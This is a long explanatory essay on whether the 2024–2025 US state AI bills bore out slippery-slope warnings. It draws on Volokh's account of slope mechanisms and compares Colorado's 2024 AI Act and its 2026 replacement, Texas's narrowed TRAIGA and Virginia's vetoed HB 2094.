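# Did the 2024–2025 state AI bills vindicate slippery-slope warnings?

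## What did the slippery-slope warnings about AI law predict?

States write most new AI law in the United States. Congress has passed no general AI statute, while state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 and 2025. Colorado enacted a broad law and later delayed it, Texas legislators narrowed a similar bill before the governor signed it, and Virginia's governor vetoed a third. Opponents of the early proposals had warned of a slippery slope in which modest rules would grow into heavy ones and one state's rule would lead to rules in all fifty. They made different predictions, so whether events bore them out depends on which prediction is being tested.

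Much of the confusion comes from treating two kinds of bill as one. A frontier-safety law binds only the developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models and aims to prevent catastrophic harm. The main example is California's SB 53, signed in 2025. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, its core duties are to publish a report on a frontier model before releasing it and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. A high-risk AI bill, by contrast, covers anyone who builds or uses AI of any size for consequential decisions, meaning those about a person's job, loan, housing, schooling, health care and the like. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed such bills, wrote in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* (2025) that they usually require developers, and often the businesses that deploy their systems, to write impact assessments before release or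 use, and require many of them to adopt a risk-management plan as well. He gave the example of a plumber who might have to write an assessment before letting a chatbot draft invoices, since an invoice affects a customer's terms of service.

Whether a bill passed also matters, because a single legislator can introduce one and most fail. Ball wrote that only a small fraction of the hundreds of AI proposals in 2024 became law, and that most of those laws dealt with malicious deepfakes or set up committees to study AI.

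### A claim about probability

The standard account of slippery slopes in law is *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a 2003 Harvard Law Review article by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. It defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where decision A, which a person might find appealing, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. A need not logically require B or be a smaller version of it.

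On this definition, a voter who likes A has to ask how good A is, how bad B would be, and how much A changes the chance of B. The added expected harm from A is the harm of B multiplied by P(B if A) − P(B if not A). Suppose a legislator values a reporting law at 10 points and puts the harm of a later licensing law at 100. If the reporting law raises the chance of licensing from 20 to 25 percent, the added expected harm is 5 points and she should still vote for it. If the chance rises from 20 to 40 percent, the added expected harm is 20 points and she should vote against it. In both cases, licensing had a 20 percent chance without the reporting law, so its passage would not by itself show that the reporting law caused it.

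Logic textbooks often list the slippery slope among the fallacies. An argument that B *must* follow from A usually is fallacious, but the weaker claim that A tends to lead to B is not. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a 2003 article in the UCLA Law Review, agrees with Volokh that this weaker claim means A makes B more likely, though perhaps not very likely. Replying that lawmakers can draw a sensible line between A and B doesn't answer Volokh, who asks whether they will. He conceded that slopes would be rare if voters were fully rational and had unlimited time for politics and simple, stable preferences, because a B that was unpopular before A would stay unpopular afterward. But real voters rely on mental shortcuts, and A can change what they think of B.

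Officials' assurances that a rule won't lead to stricter ones are weak evidence. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh recalled a member of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission only wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. It later banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants. But this sequence alone doesn't show whether the first rule helped bring about the second or attitudes to smoking were changing anyway.

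*Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* raises a philosophical objection. Slippery-slope arguments assume that people are bad at keeping to distinctions, but people will be just as bad at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so perhaps they should use none. This is a fair warning against calling every bill a slippery slope. It has less force against a claim that names the mechanism by which one step would lead to the next, because other people can check for that mechanism.

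### Three mechanisms that fit AI law

Volokh listed six routes by which gun registration might lead to confiscation and thought only two of them fairly plausible. Police would know from the registry where to search, and it might also give them legal grounds to do so. The first route is a case of *cost-lowering*, in which A makes B cheaper to carry out. In AI law, a state that already has staff reading safety reports from frontier developers could add a form for hiring software at little extra expense. Ball made a related complaint in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in September 2024, writing that it is "all too easy" to add one more disclosure form or impact assessment.

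A second mechanism is *attitude-altering*. People tend to assume that if a rule exists, the reasons for it are probably sound, and they then accept other rules that rest on the same reasons. Volokh added in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that this effect depends on what the public believes the reasons are. For example, SB 53 lends support to rules on tenant screening if people take it to mean that AI is dangerous and companies should report to the government before using it, but not if they take it to mean that a handful of extremely capable models could cause a catastrophe. Some supporters were counting on this kind of effect. Herbert Lin (2024), a security researcher at Stanford, urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, partly because a first move "establishes the legitimacy of AI regulation."

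The third works through *political power*, because the first decision changes who has influence over the next. Volokh's example in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* was voting rules, since newly enfranchised voters can vote for further changes in their own favor. An AI law that required yearly audits would create an AI auditing industry, which would have a reason to lobby for audits of more systems. But when Ball warned that teachers' unions would capture an AI regulator, a reader of Hyperdimensional answered that slopes "can often slip both ways" and that the technology industry has its own lobbyists and campaign money.

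### Who warned of what

The most quoted and most sweeping warning came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." He was writing about speech. He argued that once there is any framework for restricting even terrible content, government agencies and pressure groups will demand more and more censorship. He believed they had done this on social media and would now do the same to what AI may say. SB 53 makes developers report safety incidents, so applying the passage to it extends his argument beyond speech. "Inevitability" is also a much stronger claim than Volokh's, and Andreessen himself allowed for exceptions. Nicholas Gordon (2023) reported in *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* that these were Substack and Twitter, and that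 Twitter had by then reversed many of its earlier moderation decisions.

Later warnings dealt with legislation more directly. They contain four separate predictions: widening, copying, regulator growth and a ratchet.

Widening is the prediction that a law confined to the most powerful models will lead to rules on AI in general. It comes closest to what AI companies feared in September 2025. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that they opposed SB 53, though it was modest, as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI told lawmakers that they might be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation," referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. By Albergotti's account, CEQA began as a simple requirement to avoid environmental harm and ended up tying up building projects in long court battles. The comparison is loose, because CEQA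 became burdensome largely through lawsuits by private groups, while the state attorney general enforces the penalties in SB 53. CEQA is also a single statute that became more burdensome in use, which is not quite the same as a narrow law leading to a broad one. The industry was divided over SB 53, and Anthropic supported it, saying that it wrote existing company practice into law.

Supporters of narrow rules often say they do not want broad ones. In the comments on Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he did not favor more AI regulation in general and wanted targeted measures, starting with public reports on what companies' internal systems can do. His most ambitious proposal was to confine research on artificial general intelligence to one United Nations project. An opponent could reasonably see a slope from the reports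 to the United Nations project, and Volokh defended a presumption against small proposals from groups known to want larger ones. But that slope leads to stricter rules for the same few developers, not to rules for a bank that scores loan applications. The same is true of the fear that SB 1047 was a first step toward shutting down AI development, which a supporter of the bill attributed to its opponents in the podcast episode *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*.

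The prediction of widening would gain support if a legislature passed a frontier-safety law and then extended its duties to ordinary developers and deployers, or if lawmakers elsewhere cited such a law as their reason for a general one. The prediction would lose support if frontier-safety laws kept their thresholds session after session, or if broad laws appeared mainly where no narrow law had come first. Ball himself described how a broad law might come about without a narrow one. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, the podcaster Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about catastrophic risk should now join unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation behind one "Omnibus AI Bill." The defeat of a narrow bill would then have led to a broad one. Zvi Mowshowitz gave another reason to expect this in his August 2024 defense of the bill, *Guide to SB 1047*. He argued that if no law is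 in place when a disaster comes, legislators will pass something far harsher in a hurry.

The copying prediction was that many states would imitate one state's AI law, each with its own variations. Ball wrote in January 2025 that the largest group of major AI bills that year would more or less mimic Colorado's. Two months later the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of "dozens of copycat" bills on algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when AI systems unlawfully disfavor people in protected groups. In *Don't let the states derail America's AI revolution* (2025), R Street asks readers to imagine the early internet under 50 state internet bureaus. That autumn, its *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* made a similar case against California, contending that the state's lawmakers relish setting national trends.

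Opponents feared that copying would create a patchwork of differing state rules, all of which a company would have to satisfy. That prediction comes true only if several states enact versions of the law and those versions conflict. Bills that die in committee would count against it, as would near-identical statutes. Mowshowitz welcomed the possibility that other states might copy SB 1047, since a company could then meet most of the requirements with the same work. Ball had already pointed to a counterexample in the Colorado-style bills, which he thought differed enough to make a patchwork even though they shared a framework.

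He also gave a reason to be careful about concluding that one state's bill led to another's. The legislators behind the Colorado, Connecticut, Virginia and Texas bills had all sat on the steering committee of the same multistate working group, convened by the Future of Privacy Forum. Bills with a common source will look alike whether or not any one of them passes first. A state law can also provoke opposition. Center for Data Innovation's *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right* (2025) argues that SB 53 makes a federal compromise harder to reach by giving Republicans in Congress a position to define themselves against.

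The warning about regulator growth has the most detailed mechanism. In Hyperdimensional's 2024 *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball imagined a new state office charged with preventing AI catastrophes. Few catastrophes appear, and the staff want to show they are useful. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and teachers' unions press legislators to act. The office has no authority over schooling, but it oversees the general-purpose models the parents use. So its staff re-examine a developer's safety paperwork, find it inadequate, demand internal records and perhaps sue. Grateful legislators give the office more staff and wider powers.

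Mowshowitz attributed the same general warning, that regulators go looking for things to regulate, to both Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen. A coalition of critics made a narrower prediction in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, that the office would investigate companies' finances simply to check that no one was secretly training a model above the threshold.

This prediction would be supported if an agency brought cases over harms outside its statute or used its first powers to gain new ones, while years of only handling its filings would count against it. Ball was thinking of 10 or 20 years, so early restraint proves little. The California legislature removed the proposed office from SB 1047 before the veto, so the office never had the chance to grow.

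The last prediction is a ratchet, in which legislators tighten AI rules once they are in place and do not loosen them. Cowen (2023) made a version of this prediction before any of these state bills existed. When prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development in spring 2023, he objected in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* that politicians might extend the delay indefinitely. Andreessen's claim that the cycle of censorship can run "apparently forever" is another version. People who favor regulation agree that early choices tend to stick. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns of "enduring path dependencies" but concludes that policymakers should therefore build in safety early. A series of amendments that only added duties would support the ratchet prediction, while repeal or a lighter replacement would count against it. A postponement is harder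 to interpret because the law may still take effect later with every duty intact.

### What it would take to vindicate them

A slippery-slope warning comes true in full only if four things happen: someone takes the first step, broader or more numerous rules follow, the first step makes those rules more likely, and the rules last. They have to last because a duty that legislators repeal before anyone has to comply is not the burden opponents feared.

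The third condition is the hardest to establish because public worry about AI was rising throughout these years and could have led to both the early laws and the later ones. Better evidence would be text copied from an earlier law, sponsors who named that law as their model, or a clear difference between states that had passed an early law and similar states that had not.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Volokh noted that public awareness of a slope may stop the slide, and if a governor vetoes a bill for fear of what comes next, we can't observe whether the fear was justified. Opponents can fairly claim some credit when a governor or legislature gave that reason at the time. Without such a record, they could excuse any failed prediction by saying the warning worked.

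A bill that covered consequential decisions across the whole economy from its first draft, as Colorado's did, cannot show that narrow laws widen. It can still test the predictions about copying and the ratchet, because other states may copy it and its own legislature may tighten or loosen it. Evidence of widening would be a frontier-safety law that passed, followed by a broader law that would have been less likely without it.

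## What did Colorado enact in 2024, and what is left of it?

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to enact comprehensive AI legislation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Colorado Governor Signs Comprehensive AI Bill* (2024). Legislators postponed the law once, then replaced it in May 2026 before it was ever enforced. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps most of the rights the first law gave people turned down for a job or a loan with the help of AI, but drops most of the steps businesses would have had to take in advance to prevent discrimination.

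### How the 2024 Act would have worked

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a Denver retailer with 200 employees that bought software to score job applications would have been a deployer, and the software company would have been a developer. If the retailer's recruiters interviewed only the applicants with the highest scores, the software would have counted as "high-risk" because its scores helped them make a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. Besides hiring, the Act covered education, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

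Both companies would have had to use reasonable care to protect Coloradans from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, which the Act defined to include unlawful effects as well as unlawful treatment. If the software marked applicants down for gaps in their work history and this screened out more women than men, the retailer might have had to act even if nobody intended that result. The definition excluded software that a company used only to test itself for bias, or only to widen its applicant pool for the sake of diversity.

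"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, so the Act specified how businesses could show they had met it. If the retailer followed the Act's detailed requirements and any rules from the attorney general, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

Those requirements began with a risk-management program. The retailer had to set out which staff and procedures it would use to find and reduce the risk of discrimination, and review the program regularly. The program could follow a recognized standard, such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The retailer also had to write an impact assessment of the scoring software, repeat it every year, and update it within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to describe the software's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the risks of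 discrimination, the steps taken against them, and the plan for monitoring the software in use. The developer had to give the retailer the documents it needed for the assessment, covering the training data, the software's known limits, and the tests the developer had run for discrimination.

The law would have required the retailer to tell each applicant, before deciding, that it was using the software and why. The retailer would also have had to give rejected applicants the main reasons, including how much the score contributed and where the data came from. Those applicants could then have corrected wrong personal data and appealed, with human review if technically feasible.

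Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk program and the impact assessment if they used the software as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any assessment the developer had given them. They still owed applicants reasonable care and had to give them the notices. Ball's plumber with the invoicing chatbot would probably have been small enough to skip the assessment in Colorado.

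Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it, though she kept her rights under other laws. The attorney general could demand the retailer's risk policy and assessments, and a retailer that discovered its software had discriminated had 90 days to tell him. A business that found and fixed its own violation had a defense in court if it otherwise followed a recognized risk framework.

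### Two years of revision

The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, reported that legislators modeled it on a Connecticut bill and approved it on the last day of the session. The bill then went to Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former technology entrepreneur.

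Polis signed the bill on May 17, writing that he did so "with reservations" (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). In the same letter, he urged industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect. He accepted the aim of preventing discrimination but worried that the rules would hold back a growing industry. He also hoped the law would further a national conversation. Richards (2024), of the US Chamber of Commerce, thought the statement "sounded more like a veto." But Polis chose to put a law in place and give legislators some 20 months to improve it.

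The 2025 regular session ended without agreement on amendments to the 2024 act. In an August special session, legislators introduced four rival AI bills and passed one, SB25B-004, which moved the act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but left its duties unchanged.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, in which he criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. In April 2026, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, challenged the Act in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

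The suit led to a pause in enforcement before the Act's start date. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reported that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on April 27. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler gave a compatible account but emphasized that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 17 days after the order. The lawsuit and the June deadline may have sped up the change, but legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024, as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reported. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the original Act and its replacement.

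Apart from a few provisions, including the instructions to write rules, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does its repeal of the old Act. On paper, the 2024 duties could therefore have started on June 30, 2026 and lasted six months. The pause in enforcement covered that period, and in November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still described the old Act as "never implemented."

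Federal officials kept objecting to the old law after Polis signed its replacement. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The xAI case was still continuing in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that the case might delay the new law (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026), but on November 20 Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as the start date.

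### What changed for the employer

The retailer's scoring software falls under both laws, but its duties look quite different.

| | 2024 Act (SB 24-205) | Replacement (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No separate duty; ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management program | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after substantial modifications | No |
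| Report to the attorney general on discovering discrimination | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice before the decision | A statement to each applicant | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation to a rejected applicant | Principal reasons, the software's contribution, and the type and source of data | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days; details of the software and data on request |
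| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the software's last use | Evidence of compliance, for three years after each decision |
| Contract clauses that shift the cost of one's own discrimination to the other party | No rule | Void |
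| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for businesses that find and fix it themselves | Usually 60 days after a notice from the attorney general, until 2030 |

The biggest loss for applicants is the duty of reasonable care. Under the old Act, the attorney general could have acted against a retailer that ignored an obvious risk of discrimination in its software. Under the new one, he can act if the retailer fails to send a notice or offer a review, but a claim about the discrimination itself has to rest on other laws. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from the technology toward real-world outcomes. That description fits the explanations, which a business owes only after an adverse decision, but it fits the rest of the law less well because legislators removed the duty concerned with discriminatory outcomes.

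The new law also has a narrower test for whether a score is covered. It is no longer enough that the score could alter the decision. The score must be more than a trivial factor and actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking applicants. But the law is broader in the technology it covers, because it applies to technology that processes personal data and uses computation to guide a decision, whether or not anyone would call it AI. A fixed scoring formula might qualify, although the law exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

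Zweifel-Keegan notes that the new law has no exemption for small organizations. The old exemption covered only the risk program, the impact assessment and a public statement on the employer's website, none of which the new law requires. A shop with 20 employees therefore has less to do than before, apart from some extra record-keeping.

Some of the additions could still matter to the retailer. If a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's existing discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the retailer and the software company according to what each did wrong. A contract clause that makes the software company pay for the retailer's own discrimination is void. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. The firm also pointed to new accommodations for health care, insurance, lending and education, but these don't always extend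 to hiring. For instance, a hospital covered by the federal health-privacy law is exempt from most of the new duties when it treats patients but not when it screens job applicants.

The same legislature passed a separate chatbot law, HB 26-1263, in 2026. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. They must also tell users that they are talking to an AI. The 2024 Act included a general duty to disclose this. SB 26-189 does not, but the chatbot law includes a version of it. Both 2026 laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

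### The attorney general's rules

SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to write rules on explanations, data correction and human review by the day the law takes effect. The 2024 Act allowed him to write rules but did not require it. His office published a first draft on August 11, 2026 and a revised one on October 6, and held a hearing on October 26. The drafts are the first real evidence from Colorado on regulator growth.

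The main complaint comes from the US Chamber of Commerce. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber that the October draft goes beyond the statute in several places, including its test for whether software influenced a decision. Suppose the retailer's recruiter sees a low score, reads the application herself and rejects the applicant. The draft rule presumes that the score influenced her because it was about that applicant, she saw it, and it matched her decision. The retailer can rebut this by showing that she independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that the rule treats correlation as causation and gives employers less reason to have humans check the software.

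Crenshaw has a point about the logic, since an accurate score will often agree with a careful recruiter. But the Colorado General Assembly expressly gave the attorney general the power to clarify what "materially influence" means, "including presumptions." Crenshaw also understates the human review requirement. He writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the reviewer must also consider relevant evidence, have enough information to understand the software's output, and not simply defer to it.

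His objection about data sources is stronger. The statute requires a deployer to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, but only to the extent that it receives the necessary information from the developer. The draft rule would require each source to be named, including data brokers, schools and former employers, and presumes that the retailer knows where its vendors got their data. "Sources" could reasonably mean named sources, but the presumption is harder to reconcile with the statute's limit on what a deployer must disclose.

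The August draft would also have restored by rule part of what legislators had taken out. The 2024 Act had required employers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but SB 26-189 requires only a description of the decision and the software's role in it. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft would require principal reasons again, and a vague reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. In Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), employment lawyers warned that the August rules would create more work than the statutes suggest. The attorney general also chose to write rules for the chatbot law, which doesn't require any, because he thought companies needed clarity about matters such as their annual reports to his office.

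Some evidence points the other way. The October draft was gentler than earlier ones, and Crenshaw himself welcomed its new ways to rebut the presumption and its confirmation that applicants have no right to correct scores. When businesses asked for more time to comply, the attorney general kept the January date but wrote in his cover letter that he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that the promise doesn't bind future enforcement and leaves those terms undefined. He asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published, or failing that, for the promise to be written into the rules.

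Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* described technology, banking and other groups asking the attorney general's office for changes at the October hearing. EPIC, a privacy organization, also testified there and joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules, so an attorney general who wanted to extend his authority would have had some support.

Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of the new law, SB 26-189, assuming it needed the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law also removed his power under the 2024 Act to demand companies' risk policies and impact assessments, since those documents are no longer compulsory. In the drafts, the office interprets some of its instructions broadly, but this falls well short of the growth Ball predicted. It is early to judge, though, because the office has not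 yet brought a case under the new law. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has filed and how many companies he has given time to fix violations.

### Two readings of the retreat

Critics of the 2024 Act can say that events proved them right. The governor doubted the law on the day he signed it, legislators delayed it, and the senator who sponsored it later sponsored a lighter one. If the law was too burdensome for its own supporters to put into effect, passing it was probably a mistake.

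This is a reasonable judgment on the risk program and the yearly assessments, but it doesn't explain why legislators kept so much else. They could have repealed the Act outright, but they voted with broad bipartisan support to keep the notices, explanations, corrections and human review, and to add rules on contracts and fault. A bad first law also isn't a slippery slope by itself, and the 2024 Act was most burdensome when Polis signed it.

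Colorado can instead be read as evidence against the ratchet, because legislators passed strict AI rules and then loosened them. The SB25B-004 postponement alone would have been weak evidence, but SB 26-189 removed the most expensive duties.

But a ratchet could easily fail in Colorado. Polis had asked for changes from the start, and by 2026 xAI and the federal government were challenging the law in court. A state with a more enthusiastic governor and no lawsuit might have left its law alone. The Act also never took effect, so Volokh's political-power mechanism had little chance to work. No established business had grown up around the yearly assessments, so few people stood to lose their livelihoods when legislators dropped them.

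The chatbot law, which put new duties on AI companies in the same session, also counts against the reading that Colorado loosened its rules. SB 26-189 itself will make enforcement slightly stricter on January 1, 2030, unless legislators vote otherwise. On that date, the provision that usually gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue will expire.

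## Why was the Texas bill narrowed and the Virginia bill vetoed?

Soon after Colorado passed its Act, legislators in Texas and Virginia took up similar bills on high-risk AI. The Texas sponsor abandoned his after companies complained that it was vague and too broad, and the legislature passed a much narrower one. Virginia's legislature passed its bill by thin margins, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Both men explained their decisions by citing the burden of the bills themselves rather than later laws the bills might lead to.

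### Two Texas bills

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed HB 1709 in December 2024. That fall, he had said he wanted to create "a red state model" for other states to look at, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025). The bill would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, write yearly impact assessments, disclose the systems' limits, and tell people when AI was helping to make a consequential decision about them. Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) reported that the bill borrowed from Colorado's framework.

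In March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with HB 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed the new bill on June 22, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Both bills were named the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), so early descriptions of TRAIGA often cover duties that never became law.

HB 149 mostly bans AI built or used for certain harmful purposes. Ferraro and Saber (2025) explain in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that a company may not intentionally use AI to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or use it with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Other bans, such as those on systems made to violate constitutional rights or to produce child sexual abuse material, apply only if the harm was the "sole intent." Government agencies may not give people social scores that could lead to worse treatment.

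The comparison below draws on MultiState and on *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), which the law firm K&L Gates wrote for employers.

| | HB 1709 as filed | HB 149 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Duties for high-risk systems | Bans on listed uses of any AI system |
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination |
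| Impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Risk-management policy | Required | Optional, but can help in a defense |
| Telling job applicants about AI | Required | Not required of private employers |
| Telling the public about AI | When it is used for consequential decisions | When people deal with a state agency's AI, or a health care provider uses AI in treatment |
| State testing program | Yes | Yes |

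Suppose the retailer from the Colorado example were in Dallas and used the same software, which penalizes gaps in work history and unintentionally screens out more women than men. HB 1709 would have required the retailer to assess the software for such risks and take reasonable care to prevent them. Under HB 149, the attorney general has to show that the retailer intended to discriminate, and a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough by itself to prove intent.

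An email in which a manager says that the penalty for gaps would keep mothers out would be strong evidence of intent. A report showing that the software rejected twice as many women would not be enough. The outcome is less clear if the retailer read the report and did nothing. A court might treat this as a sign of intent, but the retailer could answer that it wanted applicants with recent experience and had merely tolerated the side effect. Ordinary employment-discrimination law still applies, but HB 149 gives the retailer little reason to commission the report. Kim Miller, a lawyer at MultiState, made a similar point in a post quoted by CIO Dive, writing that the March draft required nobody to actively make sure that AI wasn't having discriminatory effects.

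The testing program, or "regulatory sandbox," lets approved companies try out AI systems for up to 36 months without some of the usual licenses and without state agencies taking action against them. But the companies must still follow HB 149's own bans, so Ferraro and Saber call the program "only a shallow safe harbor."

Private citizens cannot sue under HB 149. The attorney general enforces it and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot. State agencies can also fine businesses they license. Capriglione told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied policies to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for each denial. This seems to overstate the law, because an insurer that made 5,000 honest mistakes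 would lack the required intent, and insurers are also exempt from the discrimination ban.

The attorney general's power to investigate is much broader. After a single complaint on his website, even an unsworn one, he can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, performance and safeguards, along with any other documents he reasonably needs. Ferraro and Saber expected many companies to face review but few to face punishment.

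### Why Capriglione started again

MultiState attributes the change to industry objections that HB 1709's requirements were vague and too broad. Free-market groups were also attacking Colorado-style bills in general, with Adam Thierer of R Street warning of a "woke AI train" running through the states.

Capriglione's account fits this explanation. He told IAPP that Colorado regulates high-risk uses of AI, while Texas tries to prevent and respond to harm from its misuse. He said legislators had listened to industry and "didn't want to be overburdensome." But he also said HB 149 was unlikely to be the state's last AI law. He thought states had been slow to pass privacy laws and wanted Texas to be early on AI. The same legislature sent the governor about a dozen other AI bills, on subjects including sexual deepfakes and health insurers' use of AI to deny care.

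Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested another motive. Congress was considering a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Texas legislators may have hoped that a lighter law would placate the ban's supporters. Capriglione said that he had filed the bill and done most of the work on it before Congress took up the ban. The proposed ban may have influenced the final version, but it doesn't explain well why he started again in March.

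### A milder bill in Virginia

Virginia's HB 2094 came from Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat. It passed the Senate 21 to 19 and the House 51 to 47, as Andrews reported in *Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*. The votes followed party lines. The bill would have taken effect on July 1, 2026.

Like Colorado's Act, Virginia's bill required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, documentation from developers, and risk programs and impact assessments from deployers, but it covered fewer decisions. According to the text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025), software counted as a "substantial factor" only if its output was the "principal basis" for a decision, with no human review or no meaningful human consideration. A retailer in Richmond that used software to score job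 applications could probably have avoided the bill by having recruiters seriously consider each one. Colorado's 2024 Act could still have applied, because the score could have altered the outcome.

The bill also left out government services and exempted 19 technologies, from calculators to many customer-service chatbots. It required deployers to write an assessment before first using a system and before using a significant update, instead of every year. It also let them reuse an assessment written for another state's equivalent law, which would have made it cheaper to comply with several states' laws. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition praised this clause in *Victory in Virginia*.

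The bill lost some natural allies because of these limits. EPIC, a privacy group, welcomed the veto in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) because it thought the exemptions made the bill almost meaningless. But Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told legislators they supported the amended version.

The R Street Institute objected that the Virginia bill was too European, and its letter to Youngkin complained of an approach that treats AI developers as "guilty until proven innocent." *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the bill with the European Union's AI Act. It found some shared definitions but far lighter duties. The bill was about 6,000 words long, and the European law almost 90,000. One close match was a list of four kinds of task that do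 not make a system high-risk. Colorado's Act had only two of the four, so here borrowing from Europe made Virginia's bill narrower.

The Virginia bill had no exemption for small businesses (Davis Polk, *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting "algorithmic discrimination"*, 2025). In this respect it was stricter than Colorado's Act, and the difference mattered later.

### The veto and the $30 million

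Governor Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed the bill on March 24, 2025. He wrote in *Governor's Veto* (2025) that the bill would discourage investment and job creation, that its "rigid framework" did not suit a fast-moving industry, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination, privacy and libel. He also said it would be especially hard on startups and smaller firms without large legal departments.

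The missing exemption gave the governor a good reason to worry about small firms. But he could have sent the bill back with an amendment adding one, as Andrews (2025) noted in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*. He didn't, which suggests that he objected to the whole approach. Supporters would have needed two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, far more votes than they had.

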